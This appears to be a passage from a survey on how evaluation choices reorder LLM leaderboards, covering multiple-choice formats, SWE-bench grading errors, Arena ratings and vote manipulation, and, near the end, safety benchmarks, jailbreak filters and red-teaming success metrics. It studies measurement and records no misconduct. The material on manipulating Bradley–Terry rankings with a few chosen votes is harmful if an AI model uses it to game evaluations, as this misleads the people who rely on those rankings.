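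Rankings can be stable even when individual answers aren't. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before choosing, it still changed its answer on 53% of the MMLU questions, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Its errors no longer favoured one position, so an evaluator who shuffled the options would get about the same total score each time.

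Some questions have options that can't be shuffled freely. "All of the above" makes no sense as the first option, and a harness that scores each option separately can't assess it. Of the MMLU questions Hanna and Feng used, 78 had such an option. On those questions, all four models were 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate when the options were scored one at a time than when the full list was shown.

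### Adding and replacing options

Accuracy falls as the list of options grows, but not at the same rate for every model. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested two small text-reading models with between 2 and 35 options and found that accuracy fits

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a − b × log(K − 1)

where K is the number of options, a measures how well the model does with two, and b measures how fast it declines. Pure guessing gives a = 0 and b = 1. The fitted values of b lay between 0.68 and 0.88 across models and sets of questions.

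If b differs between two models, their order can reverse as the number of options changes. For example, an invented model with a = 2.4 and b = 0.88 leads another with a = 2.0 and b = 0.68 by 81% to 78% with four options, but trails it by 61% to 62% with ten. These b values are the extremes of the measured range, so two models tested on the same questions may differ less.

The number of options matters less when a model can work out the answer without them. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared 5 options with 11 and found no significant difference in accuracy for GPT-4o or the Llama models on school mathematics problems, but every model's accuracy changed significantly on bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles.

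Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, varied the number and source of the wrong options. Models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error. The wrong options were error-free sentences from either an easy pool or a full pool that included harder ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
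|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 56.6 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 21.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 14.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first in every setting. EXAONE 4.0 is second with four easy options but last with 100, and last with four options from the full pool. Going from 4 to 100 options reverses the order of four of the ten model pairs with easy options and one with the full pool. Choosing harder wrong options therefore revealed much of the same weakness as adding 96 easy ones, just as hard negatives exposed weak recommenders.

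The test used only 30 sentences with errors, so each sentence changes a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. EXAONE's lead over A.X-4.0 with four easy options is smaller than that, but its 24-point deficit with 100 options is much harder to attribute to the choice of sentences. Position also matters more in a long list. With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVA X Think picked one of the first ten 53 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared there.

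An evaluator can also lengthen the list without writing new options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic and asked the model to assign one to each question. Pooling five four-option questions gives 20 options and lowers the chance of guessing all five correctly from about one in a thousand to about one in two million.

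All 18 models lost accuracy but mostly kept their order on text benchmarks, where rank correlations with ordinary multiple choice were between 0.87 and 0.97. On image and video benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.82. InternVL3-8B dropped from fourth to last of nine on MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark. On the reading test QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B 0.766 to 0.731 with ordinary options but trailed it 0.562 to 0.583 with pooled ones. Rebuilding the pools with a different random seed changed scores by up to 0.03, so this reversal could be due to chance.

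A control experiment shows that plausible wrong options caused the loss, not the longer list. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as it did with ordinary multiple choice.

Replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" tests whether a model can detect that the other options are all wrong. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this on suitable MMLU questions in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, and the scores of 28 models fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points. Replacing a wrong option instead barely changed the models' ranking (correlation 0.98). A benchmark's ranking can therefore depend on how often "None of the above" is the correct answer.

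The effect of leaving out the correct answer also depends on whether the list includes "none". In Eltahir and colleagues' pools, the instructions allowed "none" as an answer, but the list did not show it. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had nearly equal accuracy on answerable questions (0.750 and 0.753). When the correct answer was missing, Flash still chose a wrong option 28% of the time and Flash-Lite 70%. In an ordinary multiple-choice version that listed "none", those rates fell to 12% and 24%.

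### Taking the options away

The options alone can give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores 10%. The extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which another language model wrote, seem to have made the correct one easier to spot.

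Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend answer matching. The model is given only the question and writes an answer, and a second language model checks whether this answer means the same as a reference answer. They measured agreement with correct grading using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.07 for cloze scoring.

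The design of this comparison favours matching, because the matcher grades the same written answer as the reference grading, while multiple choice requires a new answer in a different format. The low π shows that multiple choice poorly predicts whether a model can write the answer to a given question. It does not show that multiple choice records the model's choices incorrectly.

Rankings also changed when models had to write their answers. Among 17 models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Several GPT models rose. The order hardly depended on which of three matchers Chandak and colleagues used. But they had to drop more than half of the questions, because many have several right answers or make no sense without the options. The remaining questions were more often about science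 and mathematics.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, give a formula for how much a model gains from the options beyond lucky guesses. With k options, let F be its accuracy on free answers and M its accuracy on multiple choice. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know would score F + (1 − F)/k, so the extra gain is

E = M − F − (1 − F)/k

Suppose model P scores 0.60 on free answers and 0.80 with four options, while model Q scores 0.65 and 0.75. Adding the options moves P ahead of Q. Guessing alone would raise P to 0.70 and Q to 0.74, so P gains a further 0.10 from the options and Q only 0.01.

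Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice performance remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models reasoned before seeing the options. Large models that could reason about the options tended to do significantly better on multiple choice than on free answers. Parupudi's test excludes such reasoning, so it can't show how this gain affects rankings.

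Answer options also help some commercial chatbots more than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 news questions, with and without five options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by amounts ranging from about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

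Scoring free answers also requires protocol choices. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video questions, used a language model to rate each free answer from 0 to 100. In a typical test, about 80% of the answers were rated between the extremes, so the threshold for a correct answer affected the score. Answers were compared with the wording of the correct option, so a model that described the right event in other words could lose credit.

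The method of matching replies to options can also nearly eliminate one model's large lead over another. In one of Hanna and Feng's tests, models saw the options but answered in words. A program then matched each reply to an option, first by exact text, then by checking whether one text contained the other, and then by similarity of meaning. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 74.3% to 59.2%, largely because the program couldn't score many of its replies. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 59%, so Qwen's lead shrank from 15 percentage points to 0.2.

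Evaluators can instead keep the options and change the scoring. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested six scoring schemes from educational testing, which reward skills such as ruling out wrong options, declining to answer or judging one's own confidence. The schemes changed the ranking of 31 models more than rephrasing the prompt did, and better predicted which models people prefer on LMArena.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

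To make a benchmark harder, its builders often remove questions that existing models answer correctly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. Part of this instability may have been noise, because on two of the benchmarks the strongest filters pushed every model close to guessing, where a few lucky answers can change the order. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that absolute scores on questions written to defeat a particular model don't measure what models can do.

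Newer benchmarks use a panel of models to filter questions. MMLU-Pro dropped MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and the coding benchmark BigCodeBench-Hard keeps tasks that fewer than half of its panel solve. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that counting a model's own answers in the filter cannot raise its score on the remaining questions, provided those same answers are the ones scored.

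This happens because a vote matters only on borderline questions. Suppose the rest of the panel has already kept 100 questions, of which model A solves 40. The last vote decides whether 20 others stay. A solves ten of these, and an outside model solves only the other ten. If A has the last vote, the ten it solves drop out and the ten it fails stay, so A scores 40 out of 110, or 36%. If the outside model votes instead, the ten that A solves stay, and A scores 50 out of 110, or 45%.

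Using stored results and random panels, Li estimated the penalty on BigCodeBench at 4.1 percentage points with a panel of eight models and 0.4 with a panel of 96. On MMLU, it was 6.5 points with eight models and 1.0 with 64. About a third of the BigCodeBench penalty remained when the models answered a differently worded prompt that was not used in the vote. Related models were also affected. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than with a more varied panel.

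These penalties are large enough to reorder models with similar scores, but clear reversals were rare in released benchmarks. Li found none on BigCodeBench-Hard. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, 261 of 2,775 model pairs changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of questions. Most of these changes involved models that scored close to chance. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random sets.

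The exception was the Llama 2 family, which had four of the eight votes. When Li added 79 models descended from the panel members, he found 36 statistically clear reversals. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a Llama 2 descendant. The panel may not be the only cause, because MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after filtering them, and the released data don't show which step removed which question.

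Selecting the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones can also make rankings less stable. Parupudi found that results on the 100 most discriminating questions were unstable for 96% of models, compared with 85% on the full set. On those 100 questions, an average of 5.7 models came first under at least one setting, compared with 5.1 on 100 random questions and 4 on the full test. Most of the increase comes from having fewer questions, and the rest from how the evaluator chose them.

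## Matching test records and model names, and choosing which models to compare

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, edit files or look things up. To rank agents, an evaluator has to use the log of each run to mark it as a pass or a fail, then match the result to the name of the system that ran. Chatbot leaderboards often have no answer key and rate each model by how often people prefer its answers to those of other models, so the rating also depends on which models it is compared with.

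Matching records or names incorrectly can cause very large errors. One mismatched name lowered scores by 59 to 82 percentage points, and two versions of a model with similar names ranked 30 places apart. Changing a few votes or opponents mostly reorders models with nearly equal ratings, but these can include the top two.

### From a test log to a pass or fail

SWE-bench tests coding agents on real bug reports from 12 Python projects. The agent writes a patch. The harness applies it and runs the project's tests, which print a log. A short program called a parser finds each required test in the log by name. Some of these tests must change from failing to passing, and the others must keep passing.

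*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the parser often misread test names. In the log for one task from the web framework Django, a test's name is on one line and its description is on the next, followed by "ok". The parser took part of the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. The researchers' improved parser checks whether the text looks like a test name and, if it doesn't, searches the earlier lines. It changed the list of required tests for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a set that software engineers had checked by hand.

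Some tests were also too weak. One bug report asked for a plotting function to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the test covered only rows where both were missing. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran them on the agents' patches and the official fix. When the results differed, two researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something.

| | Lite | Verified |
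|---|---|---|
| Wrong passes found with extra tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong passes found with the new parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong passes found in total | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

If the totals count each patch once, the two corrections overlapped on 58 patches in Lite and two in Verified. The new parser therefore added six wrong passes to the Lite total and 77 to the Verified total, almost half of the latter. Yu and colleagues did not rank the agents after each correction separately, so it is unclear how many of the rank changes came from the parser.

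On Verified, Amazon's agent lost seven of its 275 passes and an agent called devlo lost three of its 271, which turned Amazon's first place into a tie. The number of changed ranks on Lite overstates the reshuffling, because one agent's move also shifts its neighbours. In the published scores, only eight of the 946 pairs of agents reversed order, and no agent moved more than three places.

### Correct code that fails the test

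Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, so their corrections could only lower scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the opposite error, in which correct patches fail. Engineers reviewed 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

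Many of the flawed tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so an agent that fixes the bug but names its function something else fails with an import error. This is the same exact name matching problem as with film titles.

Such tests favour models trained on the answers. OpenAI found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the official fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning included details from Django's release notes about a parameter that the tests required. A model could therefore rank higher because of its training data, even if it was no better at programming.

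OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were also broken. The highest pass rate on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that score must come from broken ones. Models can pass some broken tasks because the tests accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI doesn't say how removing the broken tasks would change the ranking.

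Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. Human reviewers who checked 56 of these findings fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Removing flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and changed some rankings. The higher averages show little about the ranking, because dropping tasks that most models fail always raises the average.

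Other audits look only at failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and separates real agent failures from grading errors and broken tasks. It cannot detect false passes. Comparing two agents fairly requires checking both recorded passes and recorded failures, because weak tests may raise one agent's score while strict tests lower the other's.

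### Runs that nobody graded

Sometimes the grading program doesn't run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests agents on TAU-bench Airline, where they change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with two scaffolds, one designed for this benchmark and one general-purpose. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower.

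Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to how conversations end. The benchmark grades a run only after a formal ending, such as a transfer to a human agent or a stop signal from the simulated customer. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without triggering a formal ending. The harness graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's runs but only 51% of the general one's, and it stored the ungraded runs as failures. This is the same coverage problem as counting unmatched film titles as wrong.

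Liu graded the missing runs from the saved records, which raised the general scaffold's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the gap. Among 27 runs of the two scaffolds, 48 of 351 pairs (14%) changed order. Only one of the nine comparisons between the same model's results under the two scaffolds reversed.

The regrading treats the two scaffolds equally, but most of the gain came from tasks where the agent only had to read the database. The benchmark passes any such run that leaves the database unchanged, so even an agent that did nothing could pass. On tasks that required a change, the general scaffold's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

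HAL also reports what each run cost. Its logs often contained two entries for the same model call, one from a logging wrapper and one from the underlying software, and HAL added both. Costs were exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 instead of $74.99. Because the doubling was uneven across runs, it can make the cheaper of two agents look more expensive.

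Liu found an even larger error on a related benchmark, τ²-bench. The benchmark's command for regrading old runs identifies one type of run by a particular agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the test without the simulated user's tools. It printed warnings but still produced scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low. Regrading a similar file with the expected name reproduced its original score.

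Even a correct update can change how models rank. When τ²-bench fixed its grading of banking tasks, 4 of the 136 pairs of models on the leaderboard switched order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three problems Liu had reported to them, including one in which the grader's actions appeared in the agents' records. They added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026. By 3 November, they had not yet recalculated the costs or changed the stored records, and τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied to Liu's report.

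### Which system a name refers to

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. Its announcement cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", as Willison notes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. The leaderboard listed this version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

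LMArena then tested the downloadable version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* ranks it 32nd. Both ranks come from news reports, not from Meta or LMArena. Each rank may be fair for the system voters saw. The mistake was to treat the experimental version's rank as evidence about the downloadable one.

A year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group that launched the leaderboard, had announced that its rules limited it to publicly available models. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had disclosed the customisation in fine print, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants".

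The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that offers a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the public version is identical to the one on the site. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. But companies may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that Arena gives the model, so a customer who uses the same model without those instructions may get different answers.

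Different companies can also serve the same model with different settings. Meta advertised that Maverick could process a million tokens at once, but Willison found that Fireworks allowed 1.05 million and Together allowed only 524,000. A test with a 600,000-token document would run on Fireworks and fail on Together. None of the sources here measures how much accuracy differs between providers of the same model.

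A company can also replace the system behind a name. Willison records one of several updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same name. This is a problem for ratings because Arena's method assumes that models don't change (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026). Suppose the old version of a model beats a rival in 50% of votes and the new version beats it in 60%. If each version gets half the votes, the leaderboard shows a 55% win rate, which is wrong for both versions. Dated names such as gpt-4o-0513 and gpt-4o-0806 prevent this if the evaluator records them. The sources also give no measured difference between dated versions that shared a name.

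### Average win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings

The simplest way to rank models from votes is by average win rate, the share of a model's comparisons that it wins. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons. The site then adds a weak model, C, and compares it only with B, which wins 240 of those 300 comparisons.

| Model | Win rate before C | Win rate after C |
|---|---|---|
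| A | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| B | 40/100 = 40% | 280/400 = 70% |

B overtakes A, although no vote between them has changed, because B has had easier opponents.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. In this example, A's strength exceeds B's by ln(60/40), or 0.41, and B's exceeds C's by ln(240/60), or 1.39, so A stays first. Arena reports these strengths on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, A leads B by 70 points.

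Bradley–Terry ratings can depend on which models are in the pool, because they represent each model's strength as a single number. Suppose every pair gets 100 votes. A beats B by 55 to 45, A and C split their votes evenly, and B beats C by 80 to 20. A then has 105 wins, B has 125 and C has 70. When all pairs have the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, so B comes first. The fitted strengths give B a 57% chance of beating A, although voters preferred A. Without C, A would rank first.

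Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. It says it reweights the votes so that scores "remain unbiased" however it picks the pairs. Reweighting can correct for some pairs being compared more often, but in the second example someone still has to decide how much the votes against C should count, and A ranks first if they count for little.

Near-copies of a model can increase its influence on the ratings. If the pool contained ten versions of C, B's advantage against C would count ten times. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and note that many are modified versions of a few base models. That leaderboard used fixed tests, so near-copies could not change other models' scores, but they could in a pool where models compete for votes.

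A ranking can be unreliable even when win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings agree. *Age of LLM* (2026), which has models play a strategy game against each other, found that average points per match and Bradley–Terry gave similar rankings, but it warns that such agreement is almost inevitable with so few matches. The margins of error for the top three models overlapped.

### Removing votes or models

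Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest number of votes that could change a ranking. Their method estimates how the gap between two models would change if a given vote counted slightly less. It then deletes or reverses the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings to check the result. These are the numbers of votes it needed to change the top model:

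| Dataset | Total votes | Votes deleted | Votes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

Removing five of the 57,477 votes in the Chatbot Arena sample was enough to change which model ranked first, so the top two models were practically tied. More votes don't necessarily make first place safer. MT-Bench, where experts voted, had the fewest votes, but changing its top model took far more deletions than in the Chatbot Arena sample.

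The rest of the ranking was much more stable. Reversing the 30 most influential votes in the Chatbot Arena sample lowered Kendall's tau only to about 0.985, so roughly 15 of the 2,016 model pairs changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. Accidental errors in a few votes are therefore unlikely to matter much, but a deliberate attack could.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the overtaking model had to lead by more than the margins of error. In the Chatbot Arena sample, deleting two votes was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but meeting the stricter test took 19 deletions. Across the datasets, the stricter test took 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap. Reporting margins of error would therefore prevent many of the weakest claims, although 19 votes are still only 0.03% of the total.

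An outsider usually can't delete other people's votes but may be able to add some. Adding nine well-chosen votes also changed the top model in the Chatbot Arena sample. *Leaderboard Hacking* argues that Bradley–Terry leaderboards can be manipulated even when their operators are impartial.

Removing a whole model can change the ranks of many others. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena sample, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Tau fell by only 0.03, so most pairs of models kept their order. On MT-Bench, removing one model deleted 30.3% of the votes without changing any ranks. The most influential models tended to be those with the most connections to others.

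### Private tests and retired models

Critics of LMArena have argued that companies gain an unfair advantage by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Even if all the versions are equally good, one will score highest by chance. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects a claim that this can add more than 100 points, saying the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

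A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 2.25 standard errors above the average, or about 14 points too high. This is much less than 100 points but enough to reorder models with similar ratings.

LMArena adds that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive, and that any larger increase must come from a better model. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The 2026 rules apply a preliminary label to every model first tested anonymously, until it has enough new votes.

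The operators also promised to identify the models they had retired, and Arena now keeps a public list of them. Retiring a model stops new votes on it, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues also deleted all of a model's existing votes, so their results don't directly show the effect of retirement.

LMArena defends private testing by saying it helps companies find their best models. Users benefit from this only if the company releases the version that won, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

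## The same choices in safety evaluations

To evaluate a language model's safety, testers send it harmful requests and count how often it complies. They may also send harmless requests and count how often it refuses. They have to choose the requests, decide which responses count as harmful or as refusals, decide how to treat responses that fit neither label, and pick the version of the system to test.

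Changing the grader, the person or program that labels the responses, can shift a model's score by more than 20 percentage points and reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. For filters that block harmful content, changing the harmless examples can also change which filter looks better. There is much less direct evidence that language models change rank depending on the mix of harmful requests, which cases are dropped or which version is tested.

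### The mix of harmful requests

Suppose a pool contains requests for help with fraud and requests to violate someone's privacy. Two invented models comply with these shares of them:

| Model | Fraud | Privacy | 80% fraud, 20% privacy | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 5.6% | 11% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 6.8% | 8% |

A looks safer with the first mix (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%), and B looks safer with the second. They tie when fraud makes up five-sevenths (about 71%) of the pool. An evaluator could match the mix to real users' requests or give more weight to the most damaging harms. Publishing a rate for each category lets readers apply their own weights.

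Real pools are also uneven across categories. The benchmark HarmBench has 400 requests, of which 100 concern copyright and 25 concern harassment, so copyright counts four times as much as harassment in the average. None of the sources here tests whether changing only this mix changes how language models rank.

The closest evidence comes from filters. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of requests for harmful content, while PromptGuard 2 caught 36.7%. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% and LlamaGuard 28.9%. In a test set containing only these two kinds of request, PromptGuard 2 would catch more than LlamaGuard if less than about 24% of the requests were for harmful content.

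A pool can also include "harmful" requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked, "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that helpfully answers harmless requests in the pool gets a worse safety score.

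### From a response to a verdict

A grader makes two kinds of error, missing harmful responses and flagging harmless ones. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Yet it measures a harmful response rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that it flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second model's. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make a comparison fair. They also cite a report that two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other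 models.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show how such errors can reverse a comparison. They applied eight graders to the same responses from two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model had answered 520 harmful requests under the same attack, and one of the researchers labelled all the answers by hand. The table gives the number of responses each grader counted as harmful and, in brackets, how many of those the human labels confirm. The confirmed counts were calculated from the paper's totals and error counts.

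| Grader | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22 | 26 |
| HarmBench classifier | 23 (17) | 10 (10) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 18 (7) | 40 (6) |

Llama-3 looks safer than Llama-2 under the HarmBench classifier but less safe under OpenAI Moderation, and the human labels show little difference between them. Most of the harmful Llama-3 responses that the HarmBench classifier missed were fake news, fake reviews or other misinformation. Most of the Llama-3 responses that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged were refusals, often ones that mentioned bombs or weapons.

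The two models scored within one percentage point of each other under the other six graders. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the models was statistically significant under OpenAI Moderation but not under the HarmBench classifier. One person assigned the human labels, so they are a useful reference but not definitive. Someone who counted obvious parody as misinformation, for example, would label some responses differently.

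The cutoff for counting a response as harmful also changes the measured rate. When a grader rated the same responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a simple keyword rule did much worse, labelling fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missing most of the unsafe ones.

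### Rewording the grader's instructions

The wording of a grader's instructions can change the scores even when the same language model does the grading. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the role they gave the grader could change that share by 20.1 percentage points.

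Three of the wordings put Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a different place relative to two other models:

| Instructions | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim, expert role, version 1 | 3.9% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Check each claim, no role, version 2 | 8.9% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Judge the whole response, expert role, version 1 | 11.6% | 16.8% | 15.0% |

Sonnet is second safest of the three in the first row, safest in the second and least safe in the third. But most of the ranking was stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89. Apart from ties in the rounded rates, only two of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and both included Sonnet, which was also the grader.

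Zhang reports much higher reversal figures, such as 83.6% for Sonnet and GLM-5. That is the share of random resamples of the requests in which at least two of the 12 wordings gave different orders, not how often changing the wording reverses the pair. In the original results, Sonnet had a higher harmful rate than GLM-5 under two wordings, by 1.8 and 0.2 points.

The scores also leave out the 4.6% of verdicts that the evaluation program could not read. This share is larger than either of those margins, so the order could change if the unreadable verdicts mostly concerned one model. Zhang tried other ways of handling the unreadable verdicts and reached the same main conclusions. The sources here don't include a case where dropped verdicts alone reversed a safety ranking.

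The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points depending on the wording, compared with 5.4 or less for every other category. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and this ambiguity affects a quarter of the benchmark.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the grader from that of the requests. They gave 13 open-weight models the requests from five safety benchmarks, then scored the responses to each set of requests with every benchmark's grader. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when they swapped graders and 9.9 when they swapped requests. The grader had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. They call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

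The rankings changed most in the middle. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest models, and two models whose developers had removed their safeguards stayed among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine positions. Both the requests and the grader differed between rankings, so we can't tell how many of the changes came from each.

The five benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. Combining these categories into one safety score hides the disagreement.

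### Success rates from different studies

Red teaming means trying to make a system behave badly. Researchers usually report the share of attempts that succeed, but papers often don't explain what counts as success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grading model.

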